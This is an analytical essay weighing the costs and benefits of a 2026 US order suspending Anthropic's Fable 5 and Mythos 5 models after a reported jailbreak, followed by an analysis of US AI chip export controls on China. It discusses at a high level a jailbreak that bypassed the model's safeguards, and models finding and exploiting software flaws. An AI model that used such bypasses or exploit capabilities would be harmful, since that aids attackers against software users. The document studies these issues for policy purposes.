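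The government may also have lost confidence in Anthropic's choice of customers. It had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, who take these details from the Washington Post, add that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. If this was the real worry, the jailbreak prompted the order but was only part of the reason for it.

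Lutnick's letter of 30 June, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, listed three commitments Anthropic made to get the controls lifted. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The commitments are broad, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether Anthropic had met them.

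### Could other models do the same?

Anthropic's main argument against the order was that it did not keep any dangerous capability from attackers. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports giving other models the tasks from Amazon's report. Fable 5 had found several software flaws and written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Many less capable models found the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. All eight models Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than Fable 5.

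Such substitutes limit how much harm an order can prevent. A simple formula for the harm prevented in a year is

N × (p − s) × L

where N is the number of attackers who would have used the jailbreak, p is each attacker's chance of success with Fable 5, s is the chance with the best alternative, and L is the average loss from a successful attack. Suppose there are 200 such attackers, each success costs victims $1 million, and Fable 5 gives each attacker an 8 per cent chance. Without any substitutes, withdrawing the model would prevent $16 million of harm a year. If another model gives a 5 per cent chance, the figure falls to $6 million. If the other model is just as good, it is zero, however alarming Fable 5's abilities look on their own. Anthropic's results suggest that for the tasks in Amazon's report, p and s were about equal.

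Others gave this conclusion some support. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised an open letter against the order, whose signatories argued that the same issue exists in other leading models, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June. Their signatures show that informed people found the claim plausible, but they are not extra tests of it. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. That finding would be striking if CAISI published it,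 because the department restricted the model when it still had the old safeguards.

Anthropic had a lot to gain from these results because its flagship product was offline and it had filed confidentially to go public. Its post doesn't give the prompts, the number of attempts or the success rates, so readers can't tell whether the weaker models found the flaws as quickly as Fable 5 did, or whether the testers told them where to look. A model that finds a flaw once in fifty attempts and one that finds it every time could both appear on Anthropic's list. Other researchers could settle this by repeating the test, but they would need Amazon's unpublished report.

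Even if every result is accurate, the tasks were probably too easy to distinguish a strong model from a weak one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, described the flaws the company had seen as minor, relatively simple and already known. A task that Haiku 4.5 can do doesn't test for abilities that Fable 5 has and Haiku 4.5 lacks. The results are therefore strong evidence that Amazon had not demonstrated a new danger, but much weaker evidence that no new danger existed.

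A single report is also weak evidence about what else the jailbreak might have unlocked. If Amazon's researchers had tried it on ten random tasks and never reached a capability unique to Mythos, the true success rate could still have been as high as 26 per cent, because at that rate ten failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty. It would take about 300 failures in a row to bring the upper limit to 1 per cent. Attackers would not choose tasks at random, and would keep adjusting the technique until something worked. Anthropic's best reply is that its own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Nobody had found one by 30 June.

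On harder tasks, substitutes fell well short. The UK institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot announced in July, against leading US models that are available only through their developers. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, give the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Recent browser-engine flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chooses, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
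| Average steps completed in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The evaluators switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the gap gives a rough idea of what a universal jailbreak would have added to an attacker's open-weight tools. The gap would probably have been wider in June, because the best open-weight model before Kimi K3 scored lower on the same browser-engine tasks. An attacker could have tried to jailbreak another company's closed model instead, but Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. The reason Lutnick gave in his letter was concern about Mythos 5 falling into the wrong hands, and the test that made Fable 5's reported behaviour look ordinary can't be used to dismiss that concern.

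On the public evidence, the order probably prevented very little harm from the reported jailbreak. It may have prevented more harm if officials had good evidence of a wider bypass or of a partner passing on access to Mythos. They have published no evidence of either, and on 12 June Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The weight to give the undisclosed evidence depends partly on how much one trusts the officials who say they acted on it.

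The administration's earlier dispute with Anthropic makes that trust harder. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from using its models on Pentagon work. Herrera and Nolan say no US business had received this designation before. Anthropic sued, and a judge threw out the Pentagon's directive, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). An official who wants to punish a company may count its losses as a success, when an assessment of net benefit should count them among the harms. But the model could be dangerous even if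 the official's motive was bad, and there is evidence against explaining the June order as revenge. The government had approved the earlier list of Mythos customers, it lifted the controls within three weeks, and it also asked OpenAI to limit a release. The motive still matters because other developers have a reason to improve their safeguards if they think the model was taken offline for a security failure, but only a reason to avoid political disputes if they think Anthropic was being punished for defying the Pentagon.

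### Which gains needed a shutdown?

The most concrete gain was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while the models were offline. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases, but attackers will look for other techniques. The classifier's value also depends on whether weaker models could do everything the jailbreak allowed, as Anthropic argues. If they could, blocking the technique kept almost nothing from attackers. Supporters of the order can therefore count the classifier as a large benefit only if they reject Anthropic's comparison or think the technique could have led to something worse.

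It is unclear whether a private notice would have led Anthropic to build the same classifier. Amazon had already notified Anthropic privately, and Anthropic concluded that the finding was minor. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, rather than dismissing it as isolated. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, which is very little time to train and test a new classifier. The government could have set a deadline of two or three weeks and threatened an order if Anthropic missed it. Anthropic wanted to keep its model online and was preparing to sell shares, so it would have had strong reasons to meet the deadline.

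Compared with a deadline of that kind, the shutdown added eighteen days in which nobody could use the jailbreak. In the invented example where withdrawing Fable 5 prevents $6 million of harm a year, eighteen days would prevent about $300,000 of harm. The best argument for acting at once is the possibility of a severe attack in that time, because a real chance of one would outweigh this figure many times over. The argument is weaker if attackers could have used other models for the same attack.

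The gain in government testing mostly predates the order. Anthropic had worked with US agencies on testing before release for nearly two years, and the government had taken part in testing Fable 5's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release, according to Dawn. On 2 June, ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their frontier models before release. After the shutdown, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to work beside its evaluators, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for its research. The company describes this list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so the order may have made the promises larger or brought them forward, but it did not cause all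 of them.

The third gain, a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, is more likely than the first two to have come from the shutdown. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and says the episode showed the need for one. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The first criterion is the substitution test. If officials and Anthropic had agreed on such a scale by 11 June, they would at least have been arguing about a score, and could have agreed beforehand what score justified a shutdown. But developers have an interest in scoring their own failures low, so the scale's value depends on who applies it. The shutdown gave the government and the companies an urgent reason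 to draft a scale, but they could have started without taking a model offline.

Even if an immediate order was justified, it could have been narrower. On 26 June the department exempted trusted US organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It might have been able to include those exemptions in the first letter, which would have spared some defenders two weeks without the model. The department would have needed time to vet the organisations, but it had already reviewed Anthropic's earlier list of 111. The order restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic chose to shut out Americans too because it couldn't separate the two groups. Officials can hardly call this unforeseen, since they had demanded that Anthropic withdraw the models only hours earlier.

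### Who paid for it

Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, as saying that companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences. She said the restriction left them less time to prepare before attackers made full use of similar models. The shutdown took nothing away from attackers who had no access to Mythos 5, so the order's net effect on security for this model depends on whether any of the trusted partners would have misused it or let others gain access.

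Fable 5's ordinary customers probably lost less than the scale of the shutdown suggests. Anthropic objected that the government had recalled a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but those people had had access for only three days and could still use Opus 4.8 or rival companies' models. Most users lost the difference in quality between Fable 5 and the next best model for eighteen days. Italians had fewer alternatives during the 2023 ChatGPT block. Businesses that had already built Fable 5 into their software were worse off, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that some work stopped mid-task. Companies also had to search for hidden uses of the models. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to check internal tools, autonomous agents and any system that automatically adopts the newest model.

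Some disruption continued after Fable 5 came back, because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic admits this but gives no figure for the increase. Even a small increase could affect many people, because very few users are attackers. Suppose 10 of every million programming requests are attempts to use the jailbreak, and the classifier wrongly blocks another 1 per cent of harmless requests. For every million requests, it would stop about 10 attempts and interrupt about 10,000 legitimate requests. Each interruption is minor, because the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead, but people who repair software flaws for a living will be interrupted more than most.

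The order treated access to a running model as an export, although the Commerce Department had previously said that using software over the internet, without receiving the underlying technology, was not one. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Under the order's interpretation, any US company selling AI services to foreigners could face the same demand, and the department has not published criteria for when it would make one. By the end of June, a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers.

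The order could make AI developers more or less willing to cooperate with the government. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners at the government's request. The Straits Times reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". The restriction counts as a benefit of the order if GPT-5.6 was dangerous, and as another harm if it was not. A lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government suggested that developers might now avoid voluntary testing, since Anthropic had submitted to it and still lost its model. Stamos feared that US companies would learn not to build models that help with defensive security research, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

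The largest possible harm is a loss of US influence over how people use frontier AI, including the ability to withdraw a truly dangerous model. It is also the hardest harm to assess. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to switch off a model a "kill switch", and Woodward and Rogoyski compare it with US control of satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. The United States will lose influence if the June order causes similar duplication in AI or persuades foreign companies to adopt Chinese open-weight models. The think tank CEPA claims that European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers. That is plausible, but open-weight models were becoming cheaper and more capable anyway, so a rise in their use after June would not by itself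 show that the order caused it.

### Measuring the effects

Almost everything written about the order's consequences is argument or testimony. The debate has not drawn on any causal study of the order's effects on users, security work, rival developers or the adoption of open-weight models, though one may exist. The worldwide shutdown makes such a study difficult, but it is still possible because access returned to different groups at different times.

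US organisations on the approved list could get Mythos 5 back after 26 June, while Anthropic's foreign partners still had no access on 30 June. A researcher with records from both groups could use difference-in-differences to compare how many serious flaws they found and repaired each week. The government chose the US organisations because they operate or defend critical infrastructure, so they may have been repairing flaws at a different pace anyway. Repairs also take time, so a gap of a few days would be too short to measure much, and the comparison would become more useful the longer the foreign partners waited.

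A researcher could measure substitution using records from services that pass customers' requests to many models. These would show whether Fable 5's users moved to Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or an open-weight model on 13 June, and how many came back in July. Comparing customers inside and outside the United States would help isolate the effect of fearing another shutdown, since foreign customers have more reason to expect one. This comparison is confounded from 16 July, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and gave all customers a new reason to try an open-weight model. OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 also complicates the analysis, because the order changed what a rival offered as well as what Anthropic did.

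Share prices would be less useful. Anthropic is privately held, and the obvious listed company to study is Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic but had also reported the jailbreak. Amazon's shares might have moved because the investment looked less valuable, because investors disliked the company's role, or because of other news over the weekend after the order.

The best evidence about the order's benefit would have come from Anthropic's records. The company keeps data on customers' use of Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Between 12 June and early July, it could have searched everything users did in the model's first three days and counted how many people other than Amazon's researchers had used the technique, and for what. Many malicious uses would have supported the government's decision to act within hours, but if there were none, a deadline would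 probably have been enough. Neither of Anthropic's two statements gives a count, and the records had expired by mid-July unless the company kept them longer than usual.

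## US limits on China's access to AI chips and computing power, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022 the US government has limited which AI chips companies may sell to China, and in November 2026 it extended the limits to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. People who argue about these limits usually mix up four questions: whether the rules reduced China's computing power, whether that slowed the development of its models, whether the delay served the US government's aim, and what downsides the rules had. These questions need separate answers because China could be short of chips and still build strong models, and weaker Chinese models would not by themselves make Americans safer.

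### The rules

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred sales to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. According to Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, the goal was to keep China from gathering enough chips to build or run AI models at scale. The rules also covered machines for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions that China could still buy. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, on 17 October 2023 BIS stopped judging chips by how fast they exchange data and began to use performance density, roughly the processing power packed into a given area. This change barred sales of the A800 and H800 to China, and Nvidia moved to a weaker chip, the H20.

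President Trump loosened the rules on 8 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. In January 2026 BIS stopped refusing such sales by default and began reviewing them case by case, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech. China's government told the country's AI companies to hold off buying H200s, to protect the domestic chip industry.

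Despite these limits, Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s provide. Some operators already selling such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. It exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, an exemption that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, might try to apply more broadly. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal power to impose the rule, since the bureau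 had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was not an export and had asked Congress for a new law. The order against Claude Fable 5 also contradicted similar advice.

### Did the rules cut China's compute?

China has much less compute than the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts US compute for training AI at about 16 times China's, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The gap looks far smaller when measured by number of chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States at the end of 2025 and about 4.6 million in China, a ratio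 of about three to one. But that figure counts weak and strong chips equally, and it leaves out smuggled and rented chips.

Chinese factories cannot fill the gap soon. McGuire assumed that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make 800,000 of them in 2025, by his account double the highest public estimates, and four million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's output would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving much faster. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's share will be below 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026. The main obstacles are memory and manufacturing equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the US and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Huawei's low output is therefore better evidence about the effect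 of limits on machines than about the effect of the ban on buying Nvidia's chips.

Chinese companies have made up part of the shortage with American hardware. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026. These cards are designed for gaming and design work and fall just under the limits. One smuggling network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. Renting is the largest source of this hardware. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia carrying training data on hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take it home.

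ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) estimates that rented chips supply about a fifth of China's compute. It also estimates that they supply about a third of the compute in clusters large enough to train advanced models, equal to 1.2 million H100s. In April ChinaTalk had put the overall share at more than a third, so these estimates are very uncertain.

Enforcement can reduce the flow of servers through a particular channel. After the US government threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. A fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But Chinese customers can still rent servers that stay in Malaysia, so China's access to computing power may have fallen by much less than its imports did.

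Nobody has measured how much compute China would have had without the rules. The best direct evidence comes from purchases that BIS did not approve. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ChinaTalk, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Those chips would have added about as much compute as Chinese companies were renting from all providers combined.

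A cruder estimate uses market shares. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China, and since 2022 about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone there. If China had kept its old share, it might have about twice the compute it has now. This is rough because Nvidia's revenue included other products and because the rules were not the only constraint. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese developers lack capital as well as chips. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) puts China's AI construction at 15 to 20 per cent of US investment. McGuire argues instead that Chinese cloud companies spend little because they cannot buy the chips. Part of the shortage was also China's own choice, since Beijing gave instructions to hold off on H200s.

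### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combined many tests into one index and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. 80,000 Hours puts the gap between the best models in late 2026 at six and a half months. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so frontier abilities reach anyone who can download and run a large model after roughly the same delay.

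Other measures make the gap look tiny or huge. Stanford University's AI Index found the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026 on Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers (reported in The Next Web, 2026). Its 39-point lead means users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. But Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fell far behind the leading US models when British and American government evaluators tested its ability to exploit browser flaws. Pleasing a user in a chat is much easier than breaking into a browser, and it leaves the strongest models less room to pull ahead.

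However the lag is measured, the effect of the controls is the difference between that lag and the one Chinese developers would have had without them. If they would have trailed by four months anyway, because they started later or had less money, the controls account for two and a half months of a six-and-a-half-month lag. If they would have been level, the controls account for all of it, and if they would have been ahead, the effect is larger than the lag.

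In May 2023, the best American models already led the best Chinese models by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks. The first rules were seven months old, and Nvidia was still selling China the H800. The gap later shrank while the rules tightened, but this does not show that the rules failed, since it might have shrunk faster without them. Gaps also shrink on any test where the leading models are close to full marks.

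The United States is also a poor comparison group, because the rules affect it too. Amazon says it cannot get enough computing power to meet demand this year or next, so a chip that Nvidia cannot sell to a Chinese company goes to another customer, usually an American one. The gap then widens partly because American progress speeds up, and not only because Chinese progress slows. Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, narrows the gap by letting Chinese developers benefit when American models improve.

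### Turning a compute shortage into a delay

A simple formula gives the size of delay to expect from a given shortage. Effective compute is the amount of physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose it grows g-fold each year, and the rules leave a country with 1/k of what it would have had. The country reaches any given level late, once growth has made up the missing factor of k. This takes T years, where gᵀ = k, so

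T = ln(k) / ln(g)

If the rules cut compute to a fifth (k = 5) and effective compute grows fivefold a year, the delay is 12 months. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the same cut causes a delay of about seven months. When effective compute grows faster, losing a year of growth sets a developer back further, but the developer can make up a given loss sooner.

| Shortage | k | Delay if g = 5 | Delay if g = 15 |
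|---|---|---|---|
| China loses a third of its compute | 1.5 | 3.0 months | 1.8 months |
| China loses half | 2 | 5.2 months | 3.1 months |
| China loses four-fifths | 5 | 12 months | 7.1 months |
| China has a sixteenth | 16 | 20.7 months | 12.3 months |

The Institute for Progress's figures fit this formula. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that China should be about 13 months behind based on compute alone. With a 16-fold American advantage, that delay implies a g of about 13. McGuire says the compute used in frontier training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a g of 13 would require algorithms to become about three times as efficient each year. The institute estimates that distillation closes about half the gap, which 80,000 Hours compares to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Under the formula, with g at 13, a fourfold increase in chips shortens the delay by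 6.5 months, which is half of the 13-month delay.

But k should be the ratio of China's compute without the rules to its compute with them, and 16 is the ratio between the two countries. If the rules halved China's compute, as the crude guess from market shares suggests, a g of 13 gives a delay of a little over three months. That is half the observed lag, before any allowance for distillation.

The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that developers train their best models on a fixed share of the national supply, and that k and g stay constant. Each assumption could fail. A government could concentrate scarce chips in one company, which would shorten the delay for its best model. Researchers short of chips might find more efficient algorithms, or make slower progress because they can run fewer experiments. The rules may also reduce the growth rate instead of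 taking away a fixed share of compute. If they cut g from 5 to 4, a level that China would have reached in three years takes almost three and a half, and the delay keeps growing, so an effect that seems harmless in the first year could be serious by the fifth.

The choice of g also explains why estimates for the November 2026 rule can sound larger than they are. ChinaTalk's model measures how much later China's installed compute reaches a given level, and finds slightly more than a month of delay by the end of 2028 for every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops. Installed compute grows much more slowly than effective compute. The Institute for Progress expected China's installed compute to grow by a factor of about 1.9 in 2027, from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s to 8.8 million. At that rate, losing a third of the supply would set China back seven or eight months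 in installed compute, but only about two months in effective compute at a g of 13. ChinaTalk also warns that the gap in capability is probably narrower than the gap in compute, so the "six months of AI lead" in its title does not mean a six-month delay to Chinese models.

ChinaTalk's results depend most on how much rented compute the rule stops in practice. Commerce has to decide which licences to grant, how to interpret the exemption for recommendation systems, and whether to pursue intermediaries. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, and ChinaTalk doubts that Commerce will enforce it.

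### Late models and the distillation problem

The most direct evidence of a slowdown is a Reuters report of 26 November 2026, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu) had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 that month but had not done so. A person familiar with the matter said the new computing rule could delay the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot has been releasing a major model every six months, and expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could be delayed to about mid-2027.

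These reports rest on anonymous sources. The rule can hardly explain why Z.ai was already behind, because it was only a week old and existing data centres had 90 days to get licences. One source attributed the delay partly to American companies' safeguards against distillation. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that week, and claims that a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. If that is true, the company's best product may be less delayed than its largest one.

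The possible delay to Kimi K4 is a forecast that assumes Moonshot loses all access to computing power abroad. The model would have appeared around January 2027 on the old schedule, so a mid-2027 release would be about six months late. At a g of 13, a six-month delay corresponds to losing almost three-quarters of the company's effective compute. A loss that large is believable for Moonshot, which rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers, but it would be a bad guide to the effect on China as a whole. Moonshot is already looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

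Safeguards against distillation make the effect of the chip rules much harder to measure, because American developers tightened them at about the same time as the government tightened its rules. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, but a person familiar with the company said the safeguards had slowed the company down and that it had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. If distillation closes half of a 13-month gap, ending it could set Chinese models back by six and a half months, about three times the setback the formula gives for ending all foreign rental. If Chinese models fall several months further behind in 2027, the cause could be the safeguards rather than the chip rules.

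Each of the two policies may also have more effect when the other is in force, because a developer with plenty of chips can generate its own training data when American companies cut it off, and a developer that can copy a stronger model needs fewer chips. If so, there is no single correct way to calculate how much of a delay each policy caused.

Chan told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that the two measures should affect different stages of development. Safeguards against distillation should slow post-training, in which developers refine a model for particular tasks, and so delay updates to existing models. Limits on rented compute should slow pretraining, the much larger computation that gives a new flagship model its basic abilities. Researchers could then distinguish the effects by looking at which releases are delayed. But Z.ai's case already doesn't fit this pattern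 neatly, because the late model is a flagship and a source blames distillation.

Comparing companies would tell us more than the average lag does. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to use its chips. If all four face similar safeguards against distillation, a difference-in-differences analysis could compare how far the two groups' pretraining runs and release dates slip after February 2027. The sample would be very small, and the four companies may not depend equally on distillation. Companies that lose rented capacity abroad may also compete for chips inside China and slow the comparison group.

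### What was the delay for?

The government has stated several aims, and the same delay could achieve one without achieving another. BIS said its 2022 and 2023 rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage". In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls*. The 2026 rule is meant to stop foreign actors from using American computing power to threaten US national security, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

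Any lead is larger than it might have been, so Sullivan's aim cannot fail, and nobody can say when the United States has achieved it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Some of them wanted a longer lead so that American developers could slow down without falling behind. For that purpose, the rules help only if someone uses the extra months for safety rather than to build faster.

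The military aim is specific, but no public study measures how much the rules have weakened China's armed forces. Delays to frontier models are a poor measure of this, since an army may get most of what it wants from older models running on modest hardware. The Internet Governance Project doubts that a lead of six or nine months would decide a war. Such a lead might matter more for cyberattacks, because a few months can be enough to repair a flaw before attackers find it. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using repairs that had not yet reached users. If controls delay such abilities, defenders gain time against every attacker who would have downloaded the model.

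Rules aimed at training also leave much of the economic competition untouched, because they can hold back the best Chinese models while doing little to limit how widely Chinese businesses use AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for Congress, argues that China's factories can use open models to generate valuable industrial data without the best chips. In The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Jia Zijian, founder of the Chinese education company Inspired AI, says that companies building applications have felt little effect because few of them train their own models.

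### What the rules cost

American suppliers have lost customers. A New York Fed study of export controls, cited by the Internet Governance Project, estimated that the average affected American supplier lost $1 billion in market value, for a total of $158 billion. These suppliers' revenue fell by an average of 8.9 per cent and their workforces by 7.3 per cent. The Chinese companies that the controls targeted lost $18 billion in market value, far less than the American suppliers did.

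Those figures cover export controls since 2010, including many unrelated to AI chips, so they do not measure the cost of the rules described here. Market value is also an especially poor guide to AI chip suppliers' losses during a shortage, because a supplier that loses a Chinese order can sell to someone else. But Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge on unsold H20s because it had made those chips for China. The larger risk for Nvidia is that Chinese developers get used to Huawei's chips and software and do not come back once supply is plentiful.

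The 2026 rule has also disrupted companies that are not its targets. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the new licence list. TSMC and Samsung, which make chips that other companies design, paused some shipments to Chinese firms, including the phone maker Xiaomi. Holland & Knight warn that chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify for one of the rule's approved categories and may face immediate disruption. These interruptions will do little harm if they last only until BIS issues licences, but ChinaTalk says the bureau has become very slow to issue them.

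Critics think the most serious harm from the controls is that they strengthen China's chip industry. Domestic companies supplied less than 15 per cent of China's chipmaking equipment before the controls, according to the Internet Governance Project, and their share rose from 25 to 35 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Huawei has brought forward its Ascend 960DT training chip by nine months, to early 2027. McGuire had expected Huawei to need until the end of 2027 to produce a chip better than the H200. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen models on its own chips.

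Much of this would have happened anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that in 2014, eight years before the AI chip rules, China set a goal of having a world-leading chip industry by 2030. Beijing has also required chip factories seeking approval for new capacity to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. The American rules gave it a strong reason to do this, though it might have done so later without them. A ban on buying Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, but limits on chipmaking machines restrict how many it can supply.

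### Did the controls make Chinese AI more open?

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) suspected another side effect: developers who feared losing access to American technology would turn to open models, which nobody can withdraw. They studied four US policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 (which subsidised American chipmaking), the chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023, and a further tightening in December 2024. They counted how often developers on GitHub "forked" a project, or copied it into their own account to work on it, in the five weeks before and after each event. They compared the change among Chinese developers with the change among Americans, and compared projects related to large language models with other projects.

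After the events, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers the study counts as Chinese and by 0.012 among those it counts as American. The difference was largest around the export controls. Jin and colleagues also found more Chinese research on doing AI with less compute. They conclude only that the controls are associated with a more open and possibly more resilient Chinese AI industry, and even this association should be read with caution.

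The study inferred developers' locations from the time of day. It assigned a fork to China if it happened in hours 0 to 17, and to the United States if it happened in hours 18 to 23. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time, and if the study did too, its "Chinese" group includes the entire working day in Europe and the morning on the American east coast. The Chinese group also covers 18 hours of the day, while the American group covers six. If interest in language models had risen evenly around the clock and around the world, the Chinese count would have risen three times as much as the American one. It actually rose about 12 times as much, so the unequal hours do not explain the whole difference, but a comparison of percentage changes would have been more convincing.

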